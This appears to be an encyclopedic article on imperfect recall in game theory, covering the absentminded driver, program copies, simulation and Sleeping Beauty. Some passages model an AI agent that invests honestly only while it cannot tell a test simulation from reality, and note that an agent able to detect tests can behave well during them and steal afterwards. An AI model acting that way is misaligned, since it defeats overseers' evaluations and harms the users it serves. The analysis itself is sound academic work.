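# Information sets with several decision nodes: forgetting, copying, simulation and shared situations

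## Game trees, information sets and memory

In game theory, an information set is a group of decision points that an agent cannot tell apart when it acts. A card player who cannot see the opponent's hand has one such decision point for each hand the opponent might hold, and only one of them occurs in any deal. Sometimes, though, an agent meets two or more indistinguishable decision points in a single course of events. This happens to a person who forgets having chosen before, a computer program that runs in several copies, an agent that someone simulates before letting it act, and several people who face the same situation under the same instructions.

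In 1953 Harold Kuhn distinguished games in which players remember their own past from games in which they forget it. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) that traditional game theory had excluded forgetful players ever since. Their example of a driver who cannot remember how many exits have gone by started a dispute about how such an agent should reason. These cases have since become less exotic. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that people can run many copies of an AI agent, erase its memory or watch it act in a simulated environment.

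### Trees, payoffs and policies

Game theorists draw such situations as game trees, which start from a single point, the root, and branch as events unfold. At a decision node, an agent must choose an action, and each branch is one of the available actions. At a chance node, something outside the agent's control, such as a die roll, determines which branch is followed, with fixed probabilities. A path is one complete course of events, from the root to an end of the tree. Each end has a payoff, a number that measures how good that outcome is for the agent. The agent's expected utility is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the probability of each path. Many games have several players with separate payoffs, but most of what follows needs only one agent and chance.

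Each decision node belongs to exactly one information set. All nodes in a set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the agent could work out its position from the available actions. Suppose a dealer draws a card face down from a deck in which three quarters of the cards are red, and the agent wins 1 for naming the colour correctly and 0 for a mistake. The tree has a chance node at the root and two decision nodes below it, one after a red card and one after a black card. Both are in the same information set. The agent may believe that red is more likely, but it cannot say "red" at one node and "black" at the other.

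Information sets partition the decision nodes, so if a player at one node cannot rule out being at another, a player at the other node cannot rule out being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a kind of forgetting that does not fit this structure, in which a driver would recognise the first exit on reaching it but at the second exit could not tell which of the two it was. They thought such cases need a different framework.

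A policy gives the probability of each action at each information set. Game theorists call it a behavioural strategy, and Thompson's *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* credits the notion to Kuhn. The agent draws its action afresh each time it reaches the information set. A pure policy names a single action for each set. Game theorists also use mixed strategies, in which the agent randomly picks a pure policy once, before anything happens, and follows it throughout.

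### Remembering and forgetting

Piccione and Rubinstein define memory in terms of the agent's experience at each node. This is the sequence of information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it took there, ending with the set it is in now. An agent has perfect recall if any two nodes in the same information set have the same experience. Otherwise, it has imperfect recall.

The card guesser has perfect recall. Its experience is the same at both nodes, because it has done nothing yet and has seen only the back of a card. Suppose instead that the agent looks at the card, puts it away, and names the colour a week later with no memory of what it saw. The two nodes at which it names the colour still form one information set, but the experiences behind them differ, since one includes seeing a red card and the other a black one. An agent can also forget its own action. For example,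 someone hides a key in the left or the right drawer, forgets which, and may later open only one drawer, with a payoff of 1 if the key is there. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, call forgetting the card's colour signal loss and forgetting the action A-loss.

The drawers also show why game theorists like perfect recall. If the agent tosses a coin beforehand to choose between "hide left, look left" and "hide right, look right", it always finds the key and uses each drawer half the time. No policy does both, because an agent that tosses a coin when it hides the key and then forgets the result will look in the wrong drawer half the time, whatever it does later. Kuhn's theorem, as given in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), generalises this. A game has perfect recall if and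 only if, for every mixed strategy, some behavioural strategy reaches every node with the same probability. This equivalence is so useful that nearly all of game theory and its applications assume perfect recall.

In both of these examples, the nodes that the agent confuses lie on different paths, since the card was either red or black and the key is in only one drawer. Absentmindedness is the kind of imperfect recall in which a single path passes through the same information set more than once. An absentminded agent never has perfect recall, because it has experienced more by the later node than by the earlier one but cannot tell the two apart. It has forgotten how many times it has acted, as well as what it did. Some authors do not allow trees of this kind. The economist Itzhak Gilboa argued in 1997 that one can and should redraw every such problem without absentmindedness, and Lambert,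 Marple and Shoham later developed this proposal in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018).

### One tree told four ways

The smallest interesting case of absentmindedness has two decision nodes, one after the other, and two actions, Exit and Continue. The payoff is 0 for exiting at the first node, 4 for exiting at the second, and 1 for continuing at both.

```
 first node ---Continue---> second node ---Continue---> 1
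     |                           |
    Exit                        Exit
     |                           |
     0                           4

 (both nodes belong to one information set)
```

Piccione and Rubinstein drew this tree for a driver who sits in a bar planning the trip home. Home is off the second exit of the highway, and the first exit leads to a disastrous area. A driver who passes both exits cannot turn back and has to stay at a motel at the end of the road. The driver knows all this, and also knows that at an exit they will not be able to tell which one it is or remember whether they have passed another.

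A computer program can take the driver's place. An operator runs it on some input, and it prints either "Exit" or "Continue". If it prints "Exit", the game ends with a payoff of 0. If it prints "Continue", the operator runs a second copy of the same code on the same input, and that copy's output determines whether the payoff is 4 or 1. The second copy never had access to the first copy's output, so this version involves no forgetting.

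The same tree can describe a test of an AI agent. A user wants the agent to manage some money but suspects that it may steal, so the user first runs it in a simulation that it cannot distinguish from real life. Exit now stands for stealing and Continue for investing honestly. An agent that steals in the simulation never gets control of any money and receives 0. An agent that invests in the simulation goes on to manage the real money, where stealing is worth 4 to it and investing is worth 1. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example with a payoff of 3 instead of 4 for a successful theft.

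In the final example, a firm gives identical instruction cards to two employees at separate desks. A file arrives at one desk. If the employee there marks it "Exit", the firm earns nothing. If the employee marks it "Continue", the file moves to the other desk, where "Exit" earns the firm 4 and "Continue" earns it 1. Neither employee can see whether the other has already handled the file. The game tree is the same as before, although two people with intact memories now make the decisions.

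These stories fit the tree only if the players' roles are random and secret and the players must all follow the same rule. If each employee knew which desk came first, the card could read "first desk continue, second desk exit", and the firm would earn 4 every time. If the order is random and unknown to the employees, but the firm can give one a card that says always to continue and the other a card that says always to exit, it earns 4 when the continuing employee comes first and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. With identical cards the best it can do is 4/3. Tewolde and colleagues make the same comparison for their thief, treated as a team of two players. The team gets 3 if the players know their roles, 3/2 if the roles are random and secret but the players may follow different rules, and 9/8 if they must also follow the same rule. Only the last figure is right for the original agent. Gilboa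 had also recast the driver as two agents, and Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that his version has an equilibrium worth 2, with one agent exiting and the other continuing, which a single driver can never reach.

A policy requires an independent random draw at each visit, and copies of a program may not meet this condition. Two copies that start their random number generators from the same seed will always print the same word, so they can never produce "Continue" followed by "Exit" and receive the payoff of 4. For the agent on trial, the two nodes belong to one information set only if it cannot tell the simulation from the real situation. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emission tests. An agent that can detect tests has two information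 sets of one node each, so it can behave well in the test and badly afterwards.

When the conditions hold, Tewolde and colleagues see no sharp distinction between an absentminded agent, several copies of one agent, and symmetric agents who all follow the same rule. This is clearly right about a policy's value judged before the game starts, because the tree and the policy fix the probability of every path regardless of who acts at the nodes. It is less obvious for an agent already at one of the nodes, because the tree doesn't determine how likely the agent is to be at the first node, or whether a change of mind there would also be a change of mind at the other nodes. Piccione and Rubinstein warned that differences of interpretation that are harmless under perfect recall can change the analysis when recall is imperfect.

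### Where such trees come from

Piccione and Rubinstein did not tie the model to forgetting. They allow that a driver may hold a perfect picture of every intersection in mind and still be unable to infer that this one is the seventeenth, in which case the limit is in reasoning and not in memory. They also discuss an interpretation that the mathematician John Isbell gave in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation "forgets" because its members cannot communicate well or because it has to keep their instructions simple. The example of the employees with the card comes from this interpretation. On any of these readings the agent may not use an outside aid to keep track, so a driver who could drop a pebble in the ashtray at each exit would have to be modelled with a different tree. Piccione and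 Rubinstein wrote that only a model that clearly explained some economic phenomenon could prove the relevance of these ideas to economics, and they did not offer one.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) argue that imperfect recall is easier to model in machines than in people, because it is clear what a machine will and will not remember. They list more possible examples from AI. Programs for very large games such as poker merge many situations into one to make the game small enough to solve. Designers may also make a system forget on purpose. A driving assistant that takes over after a serious human error has to judge how good the driver is, but it may not be allowed to store information about that person. A system that runs on many machines may act on one of them without the information it has on another.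 Many users may run the same source code at once, and someone may simulate an agent to see whether a later instance can be trusted.

Not every item on the list involves absentmindedness. The poker programs mainly merge situations from different deals. Bridge is similar. Gimbert and colleagues treat the two partners as one player who can no longer see one hand when playing the other, which doesn't require any path to return to an information set. Copies and simulations are different because several instances can act in the same course of events with nothing to tell them apart.

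### Expected utility as a polynomial

The difference between meeting an information set once and meeting it twice shows up in the algebra. To find the probability of a path, one multiplies the probabilities along it: the fixed ones at the chance nodes and the policy's own at the decision nodes. Expected utility is then a sum over all the ends of the tree:

U(policy) = sum over ends z of [ payoff at z × chance probabilities on the way to z × policy probabilities on the way to z ]

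For a fixed tree, U is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. For the card guesser, let r be the probability of saying "red". Then U = ¾r + ¼(1 − r) = ¼ + ½r, which is linear in r. For the person with the drawers, let h be the probability of hiding the key on the left and l the probability of looking there. Then U = hl + (1 − h)(1 − l). This polynomial contains the product hl but no h² or l², because the agent visits each information set only once.

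In the tree with two exits, let c be the probability of Continue. The path that exits at once has probability 1 − c and pays 0. The path that continues and then exits has probability c(1 − c) and pays 4. The path that continues twice has probability c² and pays 1. So

U(c) = 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The square appears because one path uses the same probability twice. The curve rises from 0 at c = 0 to a peak of 4/3 at c = 2/3, then falls to 1 at c = 1. Adding a third exit makes the polynomial cubic. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the payoff is 10 at the third exit, 1 for going past it, and 0 at the earlier exits, so U = 10c²(1 − c) + c³. The best policy continues with probability 20/27, or about 0.74, and has an expected payoff of about 1.83. In general, the degree of the polynomial is at most the largest number of decisions on any path, and the power of any one probability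 is at most the largest number of times a path visits its information set.

Conversely, Gimbert and colleagues show how to build, for any polynomial, a one-player game whose expected utility is exactly that polynomial. For 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1, chance first picks one of the four terms, each with probability ¼. Below each term, the number of nodes the agent meets in a variable's information set equals that variable's power in the term. For 3x², the agent meets two nodes in a row in the information set for x. It receives 12 if it takes the right action at both, and 0 otherwise. The payoff is four times the coefficient to make up for the probability of ¼. For 5xy, the agent meets one node for x and one for y.

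A computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree if the player has perfect recall, but with imperfect recall the task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for trees with a single information set and a depth of three. The task is also hard in practice. Tewolde and colleagues tested algorithms on 61 problems in 2026, and a leading commercial solver finished fewer than three in ten of them within its limits.

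### When randomising helps

A single agent with perfect recall does not need to randomize. The card guesser, for example, does better by always saying "red" than by sometimes saying "black". More generally, if a single agent is not absentminded, then for every policy there is a pure policy that does at least as well, even if the agent forgets in other ways. Isbell found this result in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein proved it again.

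The proof uses the fact that if no path visits an information set twice, expected utility is linear in the action probabilities at that set. It equals a constant plus a weighted sum of those probabilities, with one fixed weight for each action. Putting all the probability on the action with the largest weight maximizes this sum, so expected utility does not fall. Repeating this step at each remaining information set in turn removes all the randomness.

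With absentmindedness the argument fails at the first step, because the expression may contain squares and higher powers. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse. In any tree with absentmindedness, some path passes through one information set twice and leaves it by a different action each time. Suppose the end of that path has a payoff of 1 and every other end has a payoff of 0. A pure policy never reaches the end of that path, because it takes the same action on both visits. A policy that gives every action a positive probability sometimes does, so it beats every pure policy. Gimbert and colleagues give the simplest example, a tree of two nodes with expected utility x(1 − x). Both pure policies have an expected utility of 0, while choosing each action with probability ½ gives ¼.

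The converse establishes only that randomising does better than every pure policy for some payoffs. In the tree with two exits, suppose that exiting at the second node paid 1 and continuing twice paid 4. Continuing with probability c at each node would then give an expected utility of c + 3c², which is highest at c = 1, so the agent should always continue. With the original payoffs, always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, while tossing a fair coin at each node earns an expected 1.25.

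An agent that tosses the coin once, at the outset, and obeys the result at both nodes earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of ½. A mixed strategy in a one-person problem averages the payoffs of pure policies, so it cannot beat the best of them. Tossing the coin again at each node helps because it lets the agent act differently at two nodes that it cannot tell apart.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give a practical example. A company installs a recommendation system on many people's phones and wants to learn, over the next day, which content works best. The phones cannot communicate until the day is over. All of them act in the same course of events and none learns what the others have shown, so a game tree can place their decisions one after another on a single path, whatever their actual order. Under a pure policy, every user would see the same content and the company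 would learn very little. If each phone makes its own random draw, the company can compare how well different content works.

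## Forgetting: the absentminded driver

While still in the bar, Piccione and Rubinstein's driver can easily find the best policy, which is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, for an expected payoff of 4/3. Game theorists call this policy ex ante optimal because it has the highest expected utility as judged before the game starts. When the driver reaches an exit, as they knew they would, they have the same preferences as before and have learned nothing new about the road. Yet Piccione and Rubinstein found that a natural calculation at the exit gives a different policy.

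### Second thoughts at the exit

The conflict is easiest to see if the driver cannot randomise. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so in the bar the driver decides to continue. A driver who follows this plan and reaches an exit is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting yields 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an average of 2, which is more than the 1 from continuing. But a driver who exits because of this argument would also have exited the first time, so they must be at the first exit. Exiting there yields 0, so they should continue after all, which makes both exits equally likely again and restarts the argument.

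With randomising, the circle disappears but the conflict remains. A driver who follows the best policy always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two thirds of trips. Over many trips, three out of every five exits the driver meets are first exits, so Piccione and Rubinstein give the first exit a probability of 3/5. Now suppose the driver can choose a new probability of continuing, x, for this exit and any later one. At the first exit the new policy is worth 4x − 3x², just as in the bar. At the second it is worth 4(1 − x) + x, or 4 − 3x. The driver's expected utility is therefore

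V(x) = 3/5 × (4x − 3x²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3x).

Keeping to the plan, x = 2/3, gives an expected payoff of 8/5. The maximum is 9/5, at x = 1/3, so the driver now wants to continue with half the planned probability. If the driver assigns some other probability α to being at the first exit, the best x is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if that is negative. This equals the planned 2/3 only when α = 1, meaning the driver is certain of being at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein considered such certainty unreasonable.

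A driver who continued with probability 1/3 from the start would earn an expected 1, less than the original plan's 4/3. The new policy is also unstable. Someone following it would believe with probability 3/4 that they were at the first exit, and would want to change their probability of continuing to 1/2. Someone following that policy would want to change it to 5/12. These revisions converge to 4/9, the only probability of continuing that the driver would never want to change. Piccione and Rubinstein call this policy time consistent. Evaluated at the bar, before the drive, it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is still less than the original plan's 4/3.

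The same conflict can arise when the best policy involves no randomness. In another of their examples, the agent meets one information set twice and then a second information set once. The payoff is 1 for going left all three times, 3 for going left, right, right, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to always go left. But an agent in the first information set who thinks both nodes are equally likely would rather switch to going right everywhere, because the payoff would be 0 from the first node and 3 from the second, an average of 1.5.

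In V(x), the new policy governs the current exit and any later one, but the probability of having already passed an exit still comes from the old policy. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this departs from the standard theory of rational choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. Whether the driver is at the second exit does depend on what he does, because he gets there only by continuing at the first. They suggest that one solution is to stop maximising expected utility at the exit in such cases.

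### Holding the other visit fixed

Piccione and Rubinstein examine another solution in more detail, which they call the modified multiself approach. It adapts an idea from the economist Robert Strotz, who proposed in 1956 treating a person whose preferences change over time as a series of separate selves. Each self decides for one moment and takes the others' behaviour as given. Similarly, the driver at an exit chooses only what to do there, and assumes that they follow the original plan at the other exit, whatever they do now.

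With a probability of 3/5 for the first exit, the two actions compare as follows:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The driver is indifferent, so tossing the weighted coin as planned is as good as any other choice. No other policy passes this test, because exiting here is strictly better if the driver expects to continue more than two thirds of the time at the other exit, and continuing is strictly better if they expect to continue less often. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in every tree, with or without absentmindedness, an ex ante optimal policy passes the test.

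The result depends on the driver's beliefs and on the driver being able to randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule under which the driver would assign probability 2/3, instead of 3/5, to being at the first exit. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver would prefer continuing to following the plan. If the only options are always to exit and always to continue, a driver who assumes the choice at the other visit is "continue" still values exiting at 2 and continuing at 1, and the original circle returns.

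Passing the test does not make a policy good, either. Suppose someone hides a key in the left or right drawer, forgets which, and earns 2 for finding it in the right drawer but only 1 for finding it in the left. "Hide left, look left" passes the test because changing only one step means losing the key. Piccione and Rubinstein used a similar example to show that separate selves can get stuck with an inferior plan. They found it plausible that a change of mind affects only the present action, and also that it carries over to later visits, but thought neither assumption valid in every case.

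### The replies

The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paper in 1997 together with several replies. Most of the replies supported exiting with probability 1/3, but they changed different assumptions to reach that answer.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. They argued that a driver at one exit can determine the action only there, because the driver is not at the other exit. They also argued that whatever the driver concludes at one exit, they must also conclude at the other, and that the driver knows this. The first point rules out V(x), in which a driver at the first exit also sets the policy for the second. The second means that the driver must expect to act the same way at both. Together they amount to the modified multiself approach, which Aumann and colleagues considered the only correct one. If several policies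 satisfy it, the driver has to choose among them in the bar, since an absentminded person can coordinate their actions only before setting out.

Gilboa's two-agent version of the problem, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, has no planning stage. Each agent is equally likely to come first, and neither controls the other. If the other agent continues with probability 2/3, an agent who has to act is first with probability 3/5. This follows from ordinary conditional probability because no agent acts twice. The comparison between exiting and continuing is then the same as before, and in the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each exits with probability 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that this setup assumes the answer, since it excludes any possibility that the driver controls their own later actions. They also doubted that anyone would think about the drive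 this way.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, examined what a change of plan can achieve when the agent will not remember making it. His main example involves forgetting but no absentmindedness. The agent can take 3 at once or enter a gamble. An agent who enters sees the result of a fair coin toss and can then leave with 2 or go on. An agent who goes on forgets the result and must choose between left and right. Left pays 5 after heads, right pays 6 after tails, and a wrong choice pays 0. The best plan is to enter, leave after heads, and go on and choose right after tails, for an average of 4.

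An agent who has just seen heads would like to go on and choose left, which gives 5 instead of 2. By Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, this makes the best plan time inconsistent. Battigalli replied that the new plan would not work. By the time the agent chooses between left and right, it will have forgotten the coin and will assume that it is following the original plan, so it will choose right and get 0. He therefore lets an agent who reconsiders change only its present action and its behaviour in situations that the original plan would never have led to. Every ex ante optimal policy is stable under this restriction. The driver can change only the present action, because the original plan may well lead to another exit.

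Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that this suits a team whose members cannot communicate, but pointed out that it may be possible to send an order even when it is impossible to send a description. For example, a field officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to tell it to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember its conclusion.

Two other contributions changed the assumptions about when the driver reconsiders and which exits a new decision covers. Halpern had the driver reconsider only on first reaching the information set, which makes the calculation at the exit the same as the one in the bar. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, tried to reconcile the other replies and objected to the idea of a single true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. He also described the approach in which the driver expects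 a newly chosen policy to hold now and at every later exit, which is the only approach in the issue that leads to exiting with probability 5/9.

### A change in value without a change of plan

In *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, Grove and Halpern raised a separate puzzle. The plan's value seems to rise from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit, even if the driver never considers changing the plan. In the bar, the driver would sell the trip for 4/3, but at an exit they would refuse that price, although they had been certain they would reach an exit. Grove and Halpern showed that the two values agree if the driver weights each path by its probability, regardless of how many exits it contains.

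Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, explained the change in value with an example in which nobody steers. A car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, and the passenger cannot tell the exits apart. The car passes both exits with probability 1/4, but at an exit the passenger gives this outcome a probability of 1/3. A ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits therefore has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at an exit.

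Each valuation is right for its own decision. A passenger who buys a ticket at an exit will buy one at every exit the car reaches. The passenger ends up with one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time, and two winning tickets a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $5. The ticket is a bad buy at the first exit and a good one at the second, and the passenger buys a second ticket only when the car gets that far. Aumann and colleagues also give an example without absentmindedness in which a probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 at points that the passenger is sure to reach. The passenger's plan for the exits does not change, so in their view the rise in value is no reason to abandon a plan.

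In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz reached a similar diagnosis by a somewhat different analysis. He accepted that the driver values the chosen policy differently at the exit because the driver's circumstances have changed, even though the driver fully expected the change. He argued that this only appears to give the driver a reason to abandon the policy.

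### Piccione and Rubinstein's answer

Piccione and Rubinstein were not surprised that specific assumptions removed the paradox, and they noted that their critics had not agreed on which assumptions to make. Aumann and colleagues had said that only a "mysterious psychic process" would let a driver at one exit control the choice at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious process would make a driver treat a change of mind as an isolated event with no bearing on the next exit, where the circumstances will be identical. They also disagreed that the version without randomising was uninteresting, because a rational agent chooses from the options it has, and these may not include a way to randomise.

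Piccione and Rubinstein added a variant in which the driver can control later behaviour. The driver uses a computer program that works out the rational policy from the payoffs and applies it at each exit. Before the program acts, the driver can type Y to carry out its decision, or N to erase the program and install a replacement that continues with some fixed probability at this exit and any later one. Typing N is worth 9/5 and typing Y only 8/5 if the original program uses the ex ante optimal policy, the replacement continues with probability 1/3, and the driver believes that they typed Y at any earlier exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found that Y is always the right answer only if the original program exits with probability 5/9.

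This variant answers the objection that the driver has no influence over the other exit, but it does not show that typing N is a good habit. Every trip passes the first exit, so a driver who always typed N would do so there and earn an average of 1 instead of 4/3. A driver who knew they had this habit would also realise that the original program could be asking only at the first exit, where N is a mistake. The argument for N works only for someone who expects to have typed Y before. Piccione and Rubinstein admitted that other tests that the 5/9 policy fails are easy to find. In their first paper they had called commitment to the ex ante optimal policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They left open how a driver without a means of commitment should reason at the exit.

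Their theorem about the modified multiself approach also depends on the kind of forgetting. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructed a counterexample in which the information sets do not partition the nodes, as when a driver would recognise only the first exit. Board also showed that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

### A laboratory test

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, wanted to know whether people in the driver's position actually change their plans. The driver's problem is common in daily life. The mothers of two of the researchers took daily blood pressure pills and often could not remember whether they had already taken that day's pill.

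In an earlier experiment, published in 2002, Huck and Müller assigned the two exits to different people, as in Gilboa's model, and found that pairs who played together repeatedly learned to have one exit and the other continue. In another, published in 2009, Deck and Sarangi made single participants lose track by giving them many problems, with five seconds for each and a second task to do at the same time. But these participants had to plan the same action for both exits, so a difference between plan and action might have arisen because they could not plan to randomise.

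Levati and colleagues let participants randomise in both the planning and action stages. Each of 144 students in Jena, Germany, filled imaginary urns with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from them. In the planning stage, they filled one urn for each of 56 road maps, and the computer used it at both exits. In the action stage, they saw the same maps and some extra ones over 144 rounds with no time limit. Each map appeared twice, in different rounds, and they filled a new urn each time. The maps came in four colours and used only a few sets of payoffs, which made them hard to remember. Ten of these sets had the highest payoff at the second exit, and one of the ten was the driver's payoffs of 0, 4 and 1 multiplied by ten.

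Every map appeared twice even if the participant had exited the first time, so the probability of being at the first exit was always ½ instead of 3/5. This does not change the ex ante optimal policy. With the driver's payoffs, the only policy that survives resetting still continues with probability 4/9, which is two thirds of the optimal probability. The proportion is the same for the other nine sets of payoffs. If people hold their choice at the other visit fixed, as Aumann and colleagues recommend, they have no reason to depart from the optimal policy.

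For half the participants, a map's first appearance was the first exit and its second appearance was the second exit. For the other half, the computer assigned the two appearances to the exits at random, so even a perfect memory would not have helped. Some participants in each half also had to guess which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

| Version | Planned chance of continuing, driver's payoffs | Chance at the exit, driver's payoffs | Chance at the exit as a share of the plan, all ten sets |
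|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order, with bets | 78% | 44% | 69% (both natural-order versions) |
| Natural order, no bets | 77% | 53% | |
| Random order, with bets | 74% | 69% | 85% (both random-order versions) |
| Random order, no bets | 80% | 76% | |

For all ten sets of payoffs in all four versions, participants continued at the exit less often than they had planned. The difference was significant at the 10% level in 37 of the 40 comparisons. One of the three exceptions was the comparison with the driver's own payoffs in the random-order version without bets.

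This is good evidence that people exit more often than they planned to, but weaker evidence that they do so by resetting their policy. The 69% in the natural-order versions is close to the predicted two thirds, but those participants knew that first exits tended to come early in the session, and they continued less often as it went on. The random order removes this clue, and the gap shrinks by about half.

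Some of the results fit neither theory. With one set of payoffs, the first exit paid 50, the second 10, and continuing past both 30, so exiting was clearly best. Participants planned to continue only 2% of the time but continued 23% of the time once they reached an exit. Continuing would make sense for someone sure they were at the second exit. In the random-order version, where a guess about the exit was no better than a coin toss, people who guessed "second" still exited more often than people who guessed "first". Levati and colleagues conclude that participants sometimes acted as if they knew where they were.

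### What forgetting costs

A driver who could remember would earn 4 instead of 4/3. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the ratio of the payoff with memory to the payoff without it, which is 3 for the driver. In this definition, recall restores only what the player once knew and did. In one of the paper's examples, a player earns 2/3 without memory, 3/2 with it, and 2 if they also learn the result of a chance event they never observed.

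Berker and colleagues show that in a one-player tree, forgetting reduces the best achievable payoff only if there is absentmindedness or a chance node. They also bound the loss from absentmindedness alone. The route home consists of one Continue and one Exit, so the driver is most likely to get home if he tosses a fair coin at each exit. This gets him home a quarter of the time and guarantees an expected payoff of at least 1, so memory can multiply his best expected payoff by at most 4. The actual factor is smaller because the best policy also takes the motel's payoff into account.

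The loss from forgetting can grow quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose a player must go left five times and then right five times to get a payoff of 1, and any mistake ends the game with a payoff of 0. A player who remembers earlier moves always wins, but one whose memory is erased after every move can do no better than toss a fair coin each time, which wins on average once in 1,024 attempts.

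Memory never lowers the best payoff available to a player who is alone in the game, because the player can ignore it. In a game with other players, memory can hurt everyone. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a free trial. Like the AI agent tested in a simulation, the bot has reason to behave honestly while it can't tell whether the trial is over, so a customer can trust it. If the bot gains a memory, the customer leaves, expecting it to steal after the trial, and both end up worse off.

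### Forgetting on purpose

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that can choose to forget and show others that they have. People can't do this reliably, but software might. Some processors have protected areas, called trusted execution environments, that keep data secret even from the machine's owner and let outsiders verify which program is running. A program running there could use information once and then delete it.

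One application of deliberate forgetting is selling information. Buyers want to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have inspected it they no longer need to pay, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. If the buyer's agent is certain to forget whatever it declines to buy, the seller can safely show the agent everything. Forgetting can also protect privacy. A program could read someone's messages while they are on holiday, pass on only the urgent ones from family and forget the rest.

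Schlegel and Sun also give an example, which they credit to Wei Dai, of a seller who earns more by forgetting customers. The same customer comes to a shop on two days and each day wants one unit of a good that does not keep. The seller does not know the most that the customer would pay, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seller who remembers the customer will raise the price on the second day for anyone who bought on the first. Customers expect this, so some do not buy on the first day. In equilibrium the seller charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers who value the good at 0.6 or more buy it. On the second day the seller charges them 0.6 and everyone else 0.3, and earns an average of 0.45 per customer over the two days. A seller who forgets the customer overnight charges 0.5 on both days. Half of all customers buy both times, and the seller earns an average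 of 0.5 per customer.

In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, forgetting produces absentmindedness. A carpet seller asks $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Each may hold out for a long time to persuade the other that they will never give in. If the buyer visibly gives up the ability to remember how long the bargaining has lasted, every moment looks the same to the buyer, so the seller gains nothing by waiting. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the buyer keeps offering $4,000 and the seller gives in.

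The buyer in the bazaar and the forgetful shopkeeper benefit only because others believe that they have forgotten. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have extracted secrets from protected hardware, for example by measuring how long its operations take, and that a program may keep a hidden copy of data it reports as deleted. The shopkeeper would have a motive to keep a secret record of the first day's sales, because they could then offer the good for 0.25 on the second day to customers who had refused it at 0.5, and raise the average total to about 0.56. Customers who suspected this would have a reason to refuse on the first day.

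## How likely each node is, seen from inside the information set

The driver's calculations at the exit depended on how likely it was to be the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein used a probability of 3/5 but also considered a rule that gives 2/3. Each figure comes from a general rule for self-locating belief, the probability an agent assigns to being at a particular node among several it cannot tell apart. Philosophers have argued about these rules mainly through a puzzle that involves no decision.

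### Sleeping Beauty

In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), Elga describes an experiment on a volunteer, usually called Beauty. Researchers put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so every waking feels the same. Beauty knows all this in advance. Elga asks what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

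The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the problem its name after learning of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper includes the same tree and gives reasons for two different answers without choosing between them.

Elga argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. When she wakes, it must be Monday with heads, Monday with tails, or Tuesday with tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, because the two wakings feel the same and the same facts about the world hold at both. So the two tails wakings are equally likely. Suppose instead she learned that it was Monday. The researchers need the coin only to decide about Tuesday, so they could just as well toss it on Monday night. Beauty should then give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and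 nobody has tossed it yet. So the two Monday wakings are also equally likely, and all three wakings must have a probability of 1/3.

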